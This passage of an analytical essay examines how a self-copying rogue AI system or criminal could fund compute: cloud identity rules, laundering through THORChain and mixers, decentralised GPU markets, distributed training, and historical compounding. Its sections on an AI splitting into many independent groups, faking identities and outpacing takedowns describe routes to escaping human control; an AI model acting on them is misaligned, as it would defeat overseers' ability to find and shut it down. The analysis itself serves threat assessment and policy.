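However, the checks would start only when a customer's total use approached the amount needed to train a model like GPT-4. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $50 million for that, which would rent about 1,900 H100s for a year at $2.95 an hour. They set the threshold high because they were mainly concerned with training powerful models, and they left regulating inference for later work. In a footnote, they consider an AI model that seeks extra compute to copy itself, and suggest making sure that every customer is a legal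 entity. A self-copying system that placed small orders would not reach their threshold.

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a much broader rule. According to the law firm Blank Rome, it would require cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run a customer identification programme, require providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and let the department restrict or forbid access for particular foreign customers or countries. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) notes that the rule would cover even free trials, so a customer could not avoid it by ordering little. But according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024), the identification requirement would apply only to foreign customers, so a foreigner with a convincing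 American identity would avoid it.

Providers objected to parts of the plan. In i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the industry group asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own statements about the AI models they train. That would save providers from inspecting private work, but a criminal would lie in those statements. The Department of Commerce has apparently never finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted.

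The rule in force, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has a narrower purpose. Since November 19, 2026, it has required a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

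Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Renting 760 H100s at $2.95 an hour each costs about $1.6 million a month. The threshold is low by past standards. An American rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, treated up to 26.9 million TPP a year per recipient as a low amount without significant security risk, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

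The new rule counts linked data centres together, so a customer can't avoid it by spreading an order over one operator's connected sites. It apparently counts orders from unrelated operators separately. Whether a supplier needs a licence also depends on what it knows. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't ignore obvious signs, but a carefully disguised front company might still escape detection.

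Whether the rule applies to a resource loop depends mainly on the customer's country. North Korea is under an arms embargo, so the rule covers a front company for its hackers if the company rents enough chips. It does not cover a gang based in Europe or an AI system using an American company. The fictional thief rents about 35 GPUs, which is far below the threshold in any country.

A bill that two members of Congress introduced in June 2026 would let cloud providers voluntarily report to the US Department of Commerce suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

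### What a provider can see

A provider charges by the chip-hour, so it knows which chips a customer uses, how many and for how long. It also knows how they are connected. Egan and Heim suggest using this information to tell what a customer is doing, because training usually needs a different kind of cluster from inference.

The provider normally cannot see the customer's programs or data. Some offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look. From outside, 35 GPUs running copies of a hacking system would look much like 35 GPUs running a customer-service chatbot. The provider might notice a suspicious payment or get a complaint from someone the customer has attacked, but an agent that robs smart contracts may need to send only a few transactions, which could leave the provider little to notice.

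A provider can therefore detect somebody training a large model fairly easily, but would struggle to detect a small criminal operation. For small orders, most of the useful evidence is about who is paying.

### How often false identities pass

Exchanges and cloud providers don't publish how many false customers get past their checks, but evidence from similar checks suggests that a determined person can often pass. In the early 2010s, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers who wanted to hide their identities. They sent more than 7,000 emails to company-formation firms, which set up companies for clients, in 182 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all.

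Stolen identities are harder to detect than invented ones because the documents are real. According to the US Department of Justice, an Arizona woman helped North Korean workers use the stolen identities of 68 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 300 companies. Employers' checks are probably weaker than a bank's, but some of those companies were large and had good reason to be careful. Cloud companies have made similar mistakes, such as accepting Charles Parks's invented companies as customers.

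A front company can also hide its owner from a provider that checks only the company. The United States began requiring companies to report their real owners in January 2024, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025. ABA Banking Journal reports that FinCEN does not expect to propose its revised customer due diligence rule until spring 2027.

Even a weak check can expose someone who has to pass it many times. Suppose a thief spreads an order over 209 cloud providers and each check catches a false identity 5% of the time. About ten providers would refuse, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 45,000. The thief still gets 95% of the chips if each provider keeps its refusal to itself. If the providers compare names, payment details and documents, ten refusals could be enough for the others to identify the thief's accounts and close them. Egan and Heim recommend such sharing,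 but warn that American competition law may restrict it.

Identity checks are a bigger obstacle for an AI system acting alone, which has no identity to show. It must fake one, steal one or find a person to act for it. In the UK AI Security Institute's simplified tests, which included an identity check, the best models of 2025 succeeded more often than not. A human partner could easily pass the check, but the police could question the partner, and the partner could keep the money.

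Stronger checks are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. Lawful customers ultimately pay for most of this, and they also have to hand over documents that someone may steal. In 2025, criminals bribed support workers for the exchange Coinbase and obtained personal data on about 70,000 customers, including images of identity documents.

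Egan and Heim expected their scheme to cost little, because only a handful of customers would reach the threshold. Lowering the threshold to a single server with eight GPUs would catch far more small operations, but it would also impose the checks on students, researchers and start-ups.

### Whether paying for compute is the easiest link to cut

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) argued that AI systems that copy themselves and adapt are a neglected danger and that the world is approaching a point of no return. The post set off a dispute about how hard such systems would be to stop.

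One side holds that, although crime is hard to prevent, it is relatively easy to stop a rogue AI system from paying for compute. On this view, the system would have to operate at the edges of society while people hunted for it. The more work it did, the easier it would be to detect, and once it spent large sums it would have to deceive the police as well as its suppliers.

The other side replies that many small providers rent out servers with eight GPUs, and that stopping every such rental would be very difficult. A rogue system could also recruit people to buy graphics cards in shops or set up fake AI start-ups. It could install chips in ordinary office buildings and divide itself into dozens or hundreds of independent groups. People on this side claim only that such a system would be hard to eliminate. They accept that the world could keep it away from most GPUs, and they don't claim that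 it could compete with a large company.

Applied to the rules of late 2026, the test for chokepoints gives different answers for large and small orders.

| Chokepoint | Share of traffic | Who can act, and when | Evidence needed | Next-best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuers | All transfers of their own coins | The issuer, within an hour of a reported theft | A credible report, or a court order | Swapping into coins without an issuer, which is hard for large sums |
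| Exchanges in Beacon Network | About 85% of centralised trading | Each exchange, when flagged coins arrive | A flag from a vetted member | Smaller exchanges and private brokers |
| Cloud providers, small orders | A small share each, among at least 209 | Each provider, at any time | Suspicion, but little information | Another provider at a similar price |
| Cloud providers, large linked clusters | Most training runs for large models | A few providers, before they sign a contract | Doubts about the customer's identity or funds | Many small orders, which suit copies but not training |

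Paying for a large cluster is fairly easy to prevent, because few providers have thousands of linked chips to spare, and they usually want to know who the customer is. They check mostly out of commercial habit, since the export rule covers only certain countries. A provider with unsold servers might be less careful.

Small orders, however, may not be checked. One participant in the dispute mentioned renting three servers with eight H100s each, a week earlier, without any identity check. Those 24 chips are about two thirds as many as the fictional thief rents. Nearly all providers in nearly all countries would have to be strict to stop the thief, who could otherwise go to another provider and rent at about the same price. Banks have worked towards such widespread checks for decades and still let criminals through.

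If crime is hard to stop, the case for cutting off payment is weaker, because a system that can break into a cloud provider can steal computing power instead of paying for it. Stolen servers are less reliable than rented ones, however, because the owner can take them back once someone notices.

The rules do support the claim that a small rogue system would be hard to eliminate. Suppose it ran as 1,000 independent groups, each renting one server with eight B200 chips. Together they would use 8,000 chips, about 1.5% of the number the Colossus 2 data centre could power, and no single order would look unusual. But each server rents for about $76 an hour, so each group would have to earn roughly $55,000 a month after all losses. The measured returns from hacking, trading and freelance work don't show that a current model could do this reliably. Many groups might run out of money before investigators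 found them.

The groups might also be less independent than they seem. Copies of one model tend to make similar choices, so they may pick similar hosts, false names and ways of moving money. Investigators who understood one group could then search for the others. Human insurgent groups and hacker networks have often survived efforts to destroy them, but their members aren't copies of one another.

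A rogue system that survives with a tiny share of the world's chips would fall further behind if leading companies keep improving their models, but it might catch up if governments slow those companies down. Some on the first side reply that a world able to agree on a slowdown could also agree to cut off rogue systems. I think cutting them off would be harder, because it would require checks on servers with as few as eight chips, while a slowdown could work by supervising the sites with tens of thousands of linked chips.

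A bill introduced in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Such an order could work quickly against a system on its developer's own servers, but if the system were spread over 1,000 rented servers, investigators would have to find them first.

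## Payment systems and compute markets without identity checks

Permissionless services do not check users' identities, but how much such a service weakens a chokepoint depends on whether anyone can still refuse a transaction.

The swap service eXch asked its users for no documents and declined to block coins from the Bybit theft. But its owners ran it on their own servers, and in April 2025 German police seized those servers along with cryptocurrency worth €34 million. In contrast, nobody can stop a deposit to Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum, because its developers gave up the power to change its main smart contracts in 2020. Many services fall between these two. They don't check identities but still need people to keep them running.

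### THORChain and the FBI's request

THORChain, which swaps coins between blockchains, is one of these. Someone who wants to exchange ether for bitcoin sends the ether to a vault. Roughly a hundred separately run computers, called nodes, jointly control the vaults. Once enough nodes agree that the ether has arrived, they sign a payment of bitcoin to the customer. Node operators put up a deposit, which they can lose for misbehaving, and share the fees.

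Two days after the Binance theft, the FBI published a list of the thieves' addresses. It asked companies and technical operators to "block transactions with or derived from" those addresses (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The request covered THORChain's node operators. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs called it "pretty extraordinary" for the FBI to single out a service like this.

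THORChain kept processing the coins, and by late November more than $600 million had passed through it, according to estimates by the tracing firms Chainalysis and Elliptic reported in AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026). Elliptic warned that the total may count some coins more than once. TRM Labs estimated that the swaps had generated up to $1 million in fees, about 0.17% of the amount swapped. The thieves' main costs must therefore come later, when they sell to a broker.

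Chad Barraford, a co-founder of THORChain, first replied that node operators have no information that isn't already public. *川普：若證實北韓犯下幣安駭案將與北韓交涉 THORChain回應FBI封鎖呼籲* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒, cites the objection that the FBI had asked the operators to stop transactions, not to hand over data. In a later video, Barraford said that 98% of THORChain's trading served people's "own individual financial freedom and liberty", and that criminals would go elsewhere if it closed.

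The 98% can't be a share of the value traded since the theft. If $600 million were 2% of that value, THORChain would have handled $30 billion in four weeks, or more than $1 billion a day, but on its busiest day during the Bybit laundering it handled about $860 million. The 98% may refer to a longer period or to the number of trades.

Whether criminals would move elsewhere if THORChain closed depends on how good the next-best route is. Bybit's chief executive reported that about 72% of the ether stolen from the exchange had gone through THORChain. Launderers relied on it heavily and came back to it after the Binance theft, which suggests that the alternatives are slower, smaller or more expensive. Closing it would probably hinder them, though nobody has measured how much.

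The operators can also evidently stop trading in a whole coin when they agree to, which is more control than the word "decentralised" suggests. In February 2025, three of them voted to halt trading in ether because of the Bybit coins, but others soon overturned the vote. On November 4, 2026, EconoTimes' *THORChain Limits Trading and Outbound Signing on Three Networks* (2026) reported that most swaps had returned but that limits remained on Cosmos Hub, BNB Smart Chain and Solana. The reason was probably technical, since fourteen nodes still needed an upgrade.

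Blocking only the thieves is harder. Greig reports that the launderers moved funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds, or about 3,500 a day. A fixed list of addresses would be out of date almost immediately, so node operators would need a constantly updated one and would have to trust whoever supplied it. Many THORChain users would object even if they had no sympathy for the thieves, because the same list could later be used to block political donations or people a tracing firm had flagged by mistake.

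### A single mixing coordinator

A coinjoin is a bitcoin transaction that combines payments from many people, so outsiders can't easily tell whose coins went where. A coordinator collects the participants' requests and assembles the transaction. Each participant signs only if the transaction returns their own money, so the coordinator never holds the coins and can't steal them. It can, however, leave somebody out.

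Almost all the coinjoins of Binance coins went through one coordinator, known as Kruw. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of Elliptic, said that its operator "refuses to block funds such as these", according to InsideBitcoins' *Binance hack* (2026). Nobody has publicly identified the operator.

The reported mixing figures make more sense as a running total of $149 million by November 20, $247 million by November 23 and $342 million by about November 26. InsideBitcoins instead describes $247 million by early November and a further $149 million by November 20, but those add up to $396 million, more than the $342 million total from Elliptic that AsiaOne later reported. If the figures are a running total, the thieves mixed about $32 million a day after November 20, so the fast pace of mid-November continued.

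The company zkSNACKs, which ran the main coordinator for the same wallet software, began refusing suspect coins in 2022 and shut its coordinator down in 2024. Users moved to others, including Kruw. If Kruw closed too, somebody could start a replacement, but it would have few customers at first, and a thief's coins are easier to trace when they are mixed with fewer people's coins. Kruw's closure might slow a thief with $3 billion for months but would hardly affect one with $50,000.

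### The law after Tornado Cash

The US Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that criminals had used it to launder large sums, including coins that North Korea stole from Ronin. The mixer's contracts kept working, but Chainalysis found that deposits fell by about two thirds in the following month. Even if nobody can switch a mixer off, sanctions can drive away most of its lawful customers, which leaves it much less able to hide a large theft.

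Six users of Tornado Cash challenged the sanctions. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, which covered only property. The court reasoned that unchangeable smart contracts are not property, because nobody can own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Criminal cases against the developers went differently. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 an American jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. The defence said Storm could not control the contracts. Prosecutors replied that the developers ran the website most customers used, profited from the service and could have added checks to the parts they still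 controlled.

Shortly after the Storm verdict, Matthew Galeotti, a US Department of Justice official, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He added that the department would not bring new charges of the kind Storm was convicted on if the software was truly decentralised and its developers had no custody of users' assets.

This leaves the legal position of THORChain's operators uncertain. Unlike the Tornado Cash contracts, their nodes sign every payment, earn fees and jointly control the vaults, which looks more like custody. A mixing coordinator never has custody, but that may not protect the people who run it. The developers of Samourai Wallet, who ran such a coordinator, pleaded guilty to an unlicensed money-transmitting charge in 2025 and went to prison.

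Prosecution is also slow. Roman Sterlingov's mixer, Bitcoin Fog, ran for about ten years before police arrested him in 2021. A federal appeals court has since upheld his conviction and found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. The threat of prison may discourage people from starting such services, but it does little to stop a loop that repeats every month or two.

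### How much money these routes can move

THORChain and the coordinator are large enough for almost any resource loop. The table compares the amounts they handled with the cost of renting Nvidia B200 chips at the late-2026 price of $9.52 per chip per hour, or about $228 a day.

| Flow | Amount per day | B200s it would rent |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for a buyer with $1 billion a year | $2.7 million | 12,000 |
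| Binance coins through THORChain, average over four weeks | $21 million | 92,000 |
| Binance coins through coinjoins, late November | $32 million | 140,000 |
| Rent for as many B200s as Colossus 2 could power | $120 million | 525,000 |
| All THORChain trading on its busiest day of the Bybit laundering | $860 million | 3.8 million |

The size of each swap matters as well as the daily total. Services like THORChain trade against pools of coins, and a large swap moves the price in the pool. In the simplest kind of pool, a customer keeps the fraction

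X / (X + x)

of the coins' value, before fees, where x is the size of the swap and X is the value of the coins on one side of the pool. With $50 million on each side, a swap of $500,000 loses about 1% and a swap of $5 million loses 9%. Other traders then restore the price, so a pool can handle a large sum over several weeks that it could not handle at once.

None of these services pays out dollars. According to AsiaOne, Elliptic thinks the launderers still need something like a private broker to get cash. Redbord expects the whole process to take months or even years. Swapping and mixing may get the launderers a better price from a broker, but they don't increase the number of brokers.

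### Agents with their own wallets

An AI system acting alone has more to gain from permissionless services than a criminal does, because it has no identity documents. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence for such a system. At the first, a person pays for the system and can switch it off. At the second, it earns enough to cover its costs but still depends on one host. At the third, it can start copies on other machines, so it survives if one host is closed. At the fourth, it can also change its methods when a platform bans it or it loses a source of income.

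The second level depends on an earning loop. The agent sells work or trades, receives payment in its wallet, pays for its model and servers, and keeps a reserve for bad weeks. The third adds a replication loop. When the reserve exceeds the cost of setting up a copy, the agent rents another machine, transfers its code, memory and keys, and starts a copy that can earn and replicate in turn. The population survives if

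λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies appear and λ_takedown the rate at which hosts or investigators shut copies down.

The two loops are connected, because an agent can't start copies faster than it can pay for them. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. If the blogging agent had used that model continuously and had no other costs, it would have had $32 left at the end of the week. At that rate, it would take more than five months to save $720, enough to run a copy for its first month. If copies ran for less time than that, on average, before someone shut them down, their number would shrink.

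The best-known agent with a wallet had far more money, but did not earn it by selling work. Truth Terminal, a chatbot built by Andy Ayrey, received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen in 2024. Its admirers then sent it meme coins, cryptocurrencies with no use beyond speculation. The chatbot's posts helped promote one of these coins, whose total value briefly passed $1 billion. Its holdings made it a millionaire on paper, but selling them quickly would have pushed down their price, and a second chatbot could not expect the same windfall. Ayrey also kept control of the chatbot's posts and money.

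Spore.fun's agents compete, reproduce and pass on altered versions of themselves. Qu and colleagues say that most such agents rely on one source of income, typically issuing meme coins, so a change in a platform's rules could ruin them.

They argue that central control by companies and governments can make self-funding agents rarer but can't prevent them from existing. That seems right, since an agent can always look for another host. The possibility that one agent survives may be enough to concern somebody worried about an agent that is hard to switch off, but a growing resource loop requires much more than survival. If controls keep such agents rare and poor, the agents may survive without ever having enough money to matter.

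### Identity in payments between agents

Companies are now building payment systems for AI agents, and these differ in whether they require a person behind the agent.

Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, the user signs a digital "mandate" that states what the agent may buy, for example a pair of shoes for up to $100. The seller and the payment company can check the signature, and it can be used in a later dispute to show who authorised the purchase. An agent with no user has nobody to sign the mandate. It could invent a user, but to pay by card or bank transfer it would still have to pass the bank's identity check.

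The x402 payment standard, which the exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, requires no account. A program requests something from a server, such as a page of data or an answer from an AI model. The server replies with a price, and the program sends a signed payment, usually in a stablecoin. The wallet is the only identification. This suits an agent acting alone, but the most common currency is USDC, whose issuer can freeze any wallet. Businesses that process the payments can also screen addresses, as Coinbase does.

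Some services that sell access to AI models also accept cryptocurrency, and Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents to depend on them. An agent that buys model access this way doesn't need its own chips unless the company behind the model cuts it off and it has to run an open-weight model instead.

### Decentralised GPU markets

In a decentralised GPU market, separate owners offer their machines, and software on a blockchain matches them with customers and handles payment. The software usually identifies a customer only by a wallet address.

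These markets are small, and their published sizes can be misleading. io.net once displayed about 600,000 connected GPUs. In April 2024, it tightened its checks after people had registered fake machines to collect rewards, and the number fell to about 10,000. Akash, one of the oldest such markets, offered between several hundred and about a thousand GPUs in 2025.

Many of the machines on these markets have gaming cards, not data-centre chips. An Nvidia RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion weights would need at least 42 of them at one byte per weight, and connections between cards in different homes are very slow. A model with 30 billion weights fits on two cards. The markets therefore suit small models much better than the strongest open-weight ones.

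Prices on these markets have often been lower than those of ordinary clouds, and in 2025 some offered an H100 for less than $2 an hour. An owner who can get $2.95 from an ordinary customer has no reason to accept less for long, so a lasting discount probably reflects poorer service. Owners may switch off their machines, reclaim them or lose their internet connection. If 2% of machines disappear each day, 100 independent copies, each on its own machine, lose two a day on average and can replace them. But a job that needs all 100 machines at once has only a 13% chance of running for a day without interruption.

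Even without an identity check, each rented machine has an owner, who can end the rental after a complaint and who may be a company with the same legal duties as any other cloud provider. Unless the machine supports confidential computing, the owner could also read its memory and, if an agent keeps the keys to its wallet there, take the money.

The main limit is the size of the compute markets that don't check identity. Renting 1,000 B200s, if a market had that many, would cost $228,000 a day, about 1% of the Binance money that passed through THORChain daily. A thief can therefore move far more money without an identity check than they can spend on compute without one. Once an operation grows beyond a few hundred chips, it has to go back to ordinary providers, which check identity.

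### Training over the internet

Researchers have found ways to train models without the fast links that normally connect the chips. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model, often for hundreds of steps, before the groups combine their changes. Other methods compress what the groups send, for instance by keeping only the largest changes and rounding them.

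At two bytes per weight, a full set of changes to a model with 72 billion weights is 144 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Compressing the changes a hundredfold cuts this to about 12 seconds, so a group that communicates only every few minutes spends little time waiting.

In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used such methods to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. Covenant-72B, finished by March 2026, is among the largest models trained this way, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens of training data. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and roughly 20 participants contributed about eight B200s each at any given time. The system scored their contributions so that a faulty or dishonest participant could not ruin the model.

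Training takes about 6 operations per weight per token, or 4.8 × 10²³ operations for Covenant-72B. At 40% of their top speed, 160 B200s would need about 38 days for this, and renting them would cost about $1.4 million at late-2026 prices. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, a frontier model from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, about a thousand times as many.

The gap between the largest training runs over the internet and frontier runs has been narrowing. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in about five years. But the internet runs started as tiny experiments, and such growth usually slows once runs become expensive.

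Memory is another obstacle. Training a model takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the chips must store the recent history of each weight's changes as well as the weight itself. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs 16 terabytes, or at least 89 B200s, and with methods like DiLoCo each group of chips needs that much. Splitting one copy of the model among several sites would reduce the memory needed at each site, but the sites would have to exchange data during every step.

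If a buyer with $1 billion spread an order over 209 clouds, the roughly 57 B200s at each cloud would have enough memory to train a model with about 640 billion weights. In 90 days, all 12,000 chips could perform nearly 180 times as many operations as it took to train Covenant-72B. Small orders at many providers might therefore support a serious training run, which would make checks on large clusters less effective. But nobody has shown that the methods work well with ten times as many groups and a model nine times as large. Groups that train separately for longer also tend to learn less from each batch.

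In this table, a small persistent operation is one that runs on one or a few servers. The judgments assume that it can earn enough to pay for them.

| Route | Small persistent operation | Thousands of copies | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissionless swaps and mixing | Enough | Enough, but cashing out stays slow | Enough to move the money, not to spend it |
| Payments between agents | Enough for data and model access | Only while sellers and issuers tolerate it | Not suitable |
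| Decentralised GPU markets | Enough, especially for small models | Enough for small models, too few large servers for strong ones | Far too small |
| Training over the internet | Useful for improving small models | Not needed to run copies | About a thousandth of a 2025 frontier run so far |

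## How fast people and companies have compounded a single advantage

Most tests of AI systems cover a single step of a resource loop. Human organisations have run whole loops for years or decades, using one advantage to gain money or territory, which they then used to extend that advantage. Good records show how fast two hedge funds, the East India Company and the leading AI developers grew.

They are famous partly because they grew so fast, so their results are closer to the best people have achieved than to typical results. In mid-1998, there were between 2,500 and 3,500 hedge funds, of which perhaps a few dozen had more than $1 billion in capital, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999).

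### Medallion

The Medallion fund belongs to Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician James Simons founded. Its edge is a set of algorithms for trading shares, bonds and commodities. The finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 invested in the fund in 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million by the end of 2018, or 63.3% a year before fees, according to a summary by the research site CXO Advisory. The fund never had a losing year before fees in that time, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*.

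At 63.3% a year, money doubles about every 17 months. With about 250 trading days in a year, that requires an average gain of only about 0.2% per day. Medallion's record therefore comes from compounding small daily gains over thousands of trading days.

The $398.7 million is hypothetical, because Simons did not let the money accumulate. He believed the algorithms would stop working if the fund got too large. Fortune (2024) reports that he stopped taking new money from clients in 1993, removed outside investors entirely in 2005 and paid out profits every year. The fund held about $6 billion in July 2007, according to Bloomberg, and the newsletter Quant Enthusiasts (2026) puts the fund's current cap at roughly $10 billion. The fund has therefore grown by less than 3% a year since 2007. If investors had left everything in and the fund had kept earning 38.5% a year after fees, as it did from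 1990 to 2006, it would now hold nearly $3 trillion.

Simons's caution fits the square-root law of market impact, under which larger trades lose more of their edge. Renaissance's bigger funds have also done less well than Medallion. In 2016, one earned 21.5% after fees and another 10.7%, while Medallion earned 25%, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020).

A fund that has stopped growing can still pay for a lot of compute. At its average return of 66%, a $10 billion fund makes about $6.6 billion a year before fees, enough to rent 79,000 B200s at late-2026 prices. But it would make about the same amount the following year, so its owner's income wouldn't compound.

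### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), which opened in 1994, had a small advantage and borrowed to multiply its returns. It mostly bet that unusually wide gaps between the prices of related investments would narrow. The fund earned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996, and just under 20% in 1997.

At the end of 1997, LTCM returned $2.7 billion to its investors, leaving it with $4.8 billion of capital. It apparently kept its investments at the same size, so it relied more heavily on borrowed money. By August 1998 it held more than $125 billion in assets, over 25 times its capital at the start of the year. With $25 of assets for each dollar of capital, a 1% rise in the value of the assets adds 25% to the capital, before interest, and a 4% fall wipes the capital out.

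Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts on August 17, 1998. Investors rushed into safe assets, and the price gaps LTCM had bet on widened instead of narrowing. LTCM lost $1.8 billion that month, which was about 1.4% of its assets but 44% of its remaining capital. Its positions were too large to sell quickly, and its lenders demanded more collateral. In September, 14 financial firms put in $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund.

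At that price, the original investors' remaining 10% was worth about $400 million, compared with $4.8 billion in January. A dollar invested at the start of 1995 and left in would have been worth about $2.30 three years later and about 20 cents after the rescue. Investors who took money out in 1997 did much better. The borrowing that had increased profits also made it possible for a single round of losses to end the loop.

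### The East India Company

The English East India Company was a trading company with its own army. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 troops against 50,000. In 1764 around 7,000 of its soldiers beat nearly 40,000 at Buxar, according to the National Army Museum. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal. It spent most of this revenue on more troops, who helped it win more territory to tax.

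Roy (2010), in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, estimates the revenue of British territories and of the Indian states over this period.

| Year | British territories | Indian states |
|---|---|---|
| 1707–09 | None | £38 million |
| 1764 | £3 million | No estimate |
| 1800 | £8 million | £14–21 million |
| 1818 | £13 million | No estimate |
| 1853 | £21 million | £13 million |

British revenue grew by about 2.8% a year between 1764 and 1818, doubling roughly every 26 years, and then by 1.4% a year until 1853. Revenue did not jump after the Company took over Bengal's taxes, and a catastrophic famine in 1770 destroyed some of the early gains.

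The Company's army grew faster than its revenue. According to the encyclopedia article *Indian Army*, between 1763 and 1805 the Bengal force grew from 6,680 to 64,000 men, the Madras force from 9,000 to 64,000 and the Bombay force from 2,550 to 26,500. Together they grew from about 18,000 to 154,500, or 5.2% a year. Borrowing helped to pay for the larger army. The Company's debt rose from 120% of its annual revenue in 1793 to more than 300% in 1809, and it raised 90% of its war finance in India.

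Roy doubts that European weapons and tactics explain this success, because Indian rulers hired European officers and most of the Company's soldiers were Indian. He puts more weight on land and taxation. In the 1790s Bengal yielded about £52 per square mile, compared with around £33 or a little more in the territory of the Marathas, the Company's main rivals. The Company also made landlords' estates easier to sell, and auctioned those whose owners failed to pay their taxes. Its rivals often paid military commanders with rights to land and taxes, so long wars reduced their future revenue while strengthening the Company's loop.

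Expansion slowed once few independent rivals remained. According to the National Army Museum, misrule and a series of financial crises led to government bail-outs, more state control and the loss of the Company's trading monopolies.

### AI developers since 2023

The leading AI developers sell access to their models and spend the money on data centres, where they serve customers and train better models. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI's quarterly revenue reached $10 billion for the first time (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

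*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts OpenAI's operating losses at $10.9 billion in that quarter and $10.1 billion in the one before. Together, these figures show how much of each company's spending its customers covered.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth over one year | 12.3-fold | 2.6-fold |
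| Growth over one quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Share of operating costs covered by revenue | 97% | 48% |
| Revenue per dollar of the previous quarter's costs | $1.60 | $0.60 |

The last row is a crude estimate of loop gain that assumes spending pays off one quarter later. Some spending, such as research, takes longer to pay off, and some of the revenue would have come in anyway. The companies also count sales differently: Anthropic includes all sales of its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some partners' sales, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). Even so, the gap between the companies is large. By this estimate, Anthropic could grow on customer revenue alone, while OpenAI would shrink without investors.

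Anthropic has investors too, but it has used little of their money so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's share-sale documents that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, the first time this had happened, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that investors bought 980 million Anthropic shares in November at $83 each, about $81 billion in total. Some of that money went to existing shareholders, who were also selling shares, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows.

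Anthropic has had trouble getting enough compute cheaply. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that it spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. At $9.52 an hour each, $5.0 billion would rent about 240,000 B200s for the quarter. The company has also committed to spending about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the plan depends on continued growth.

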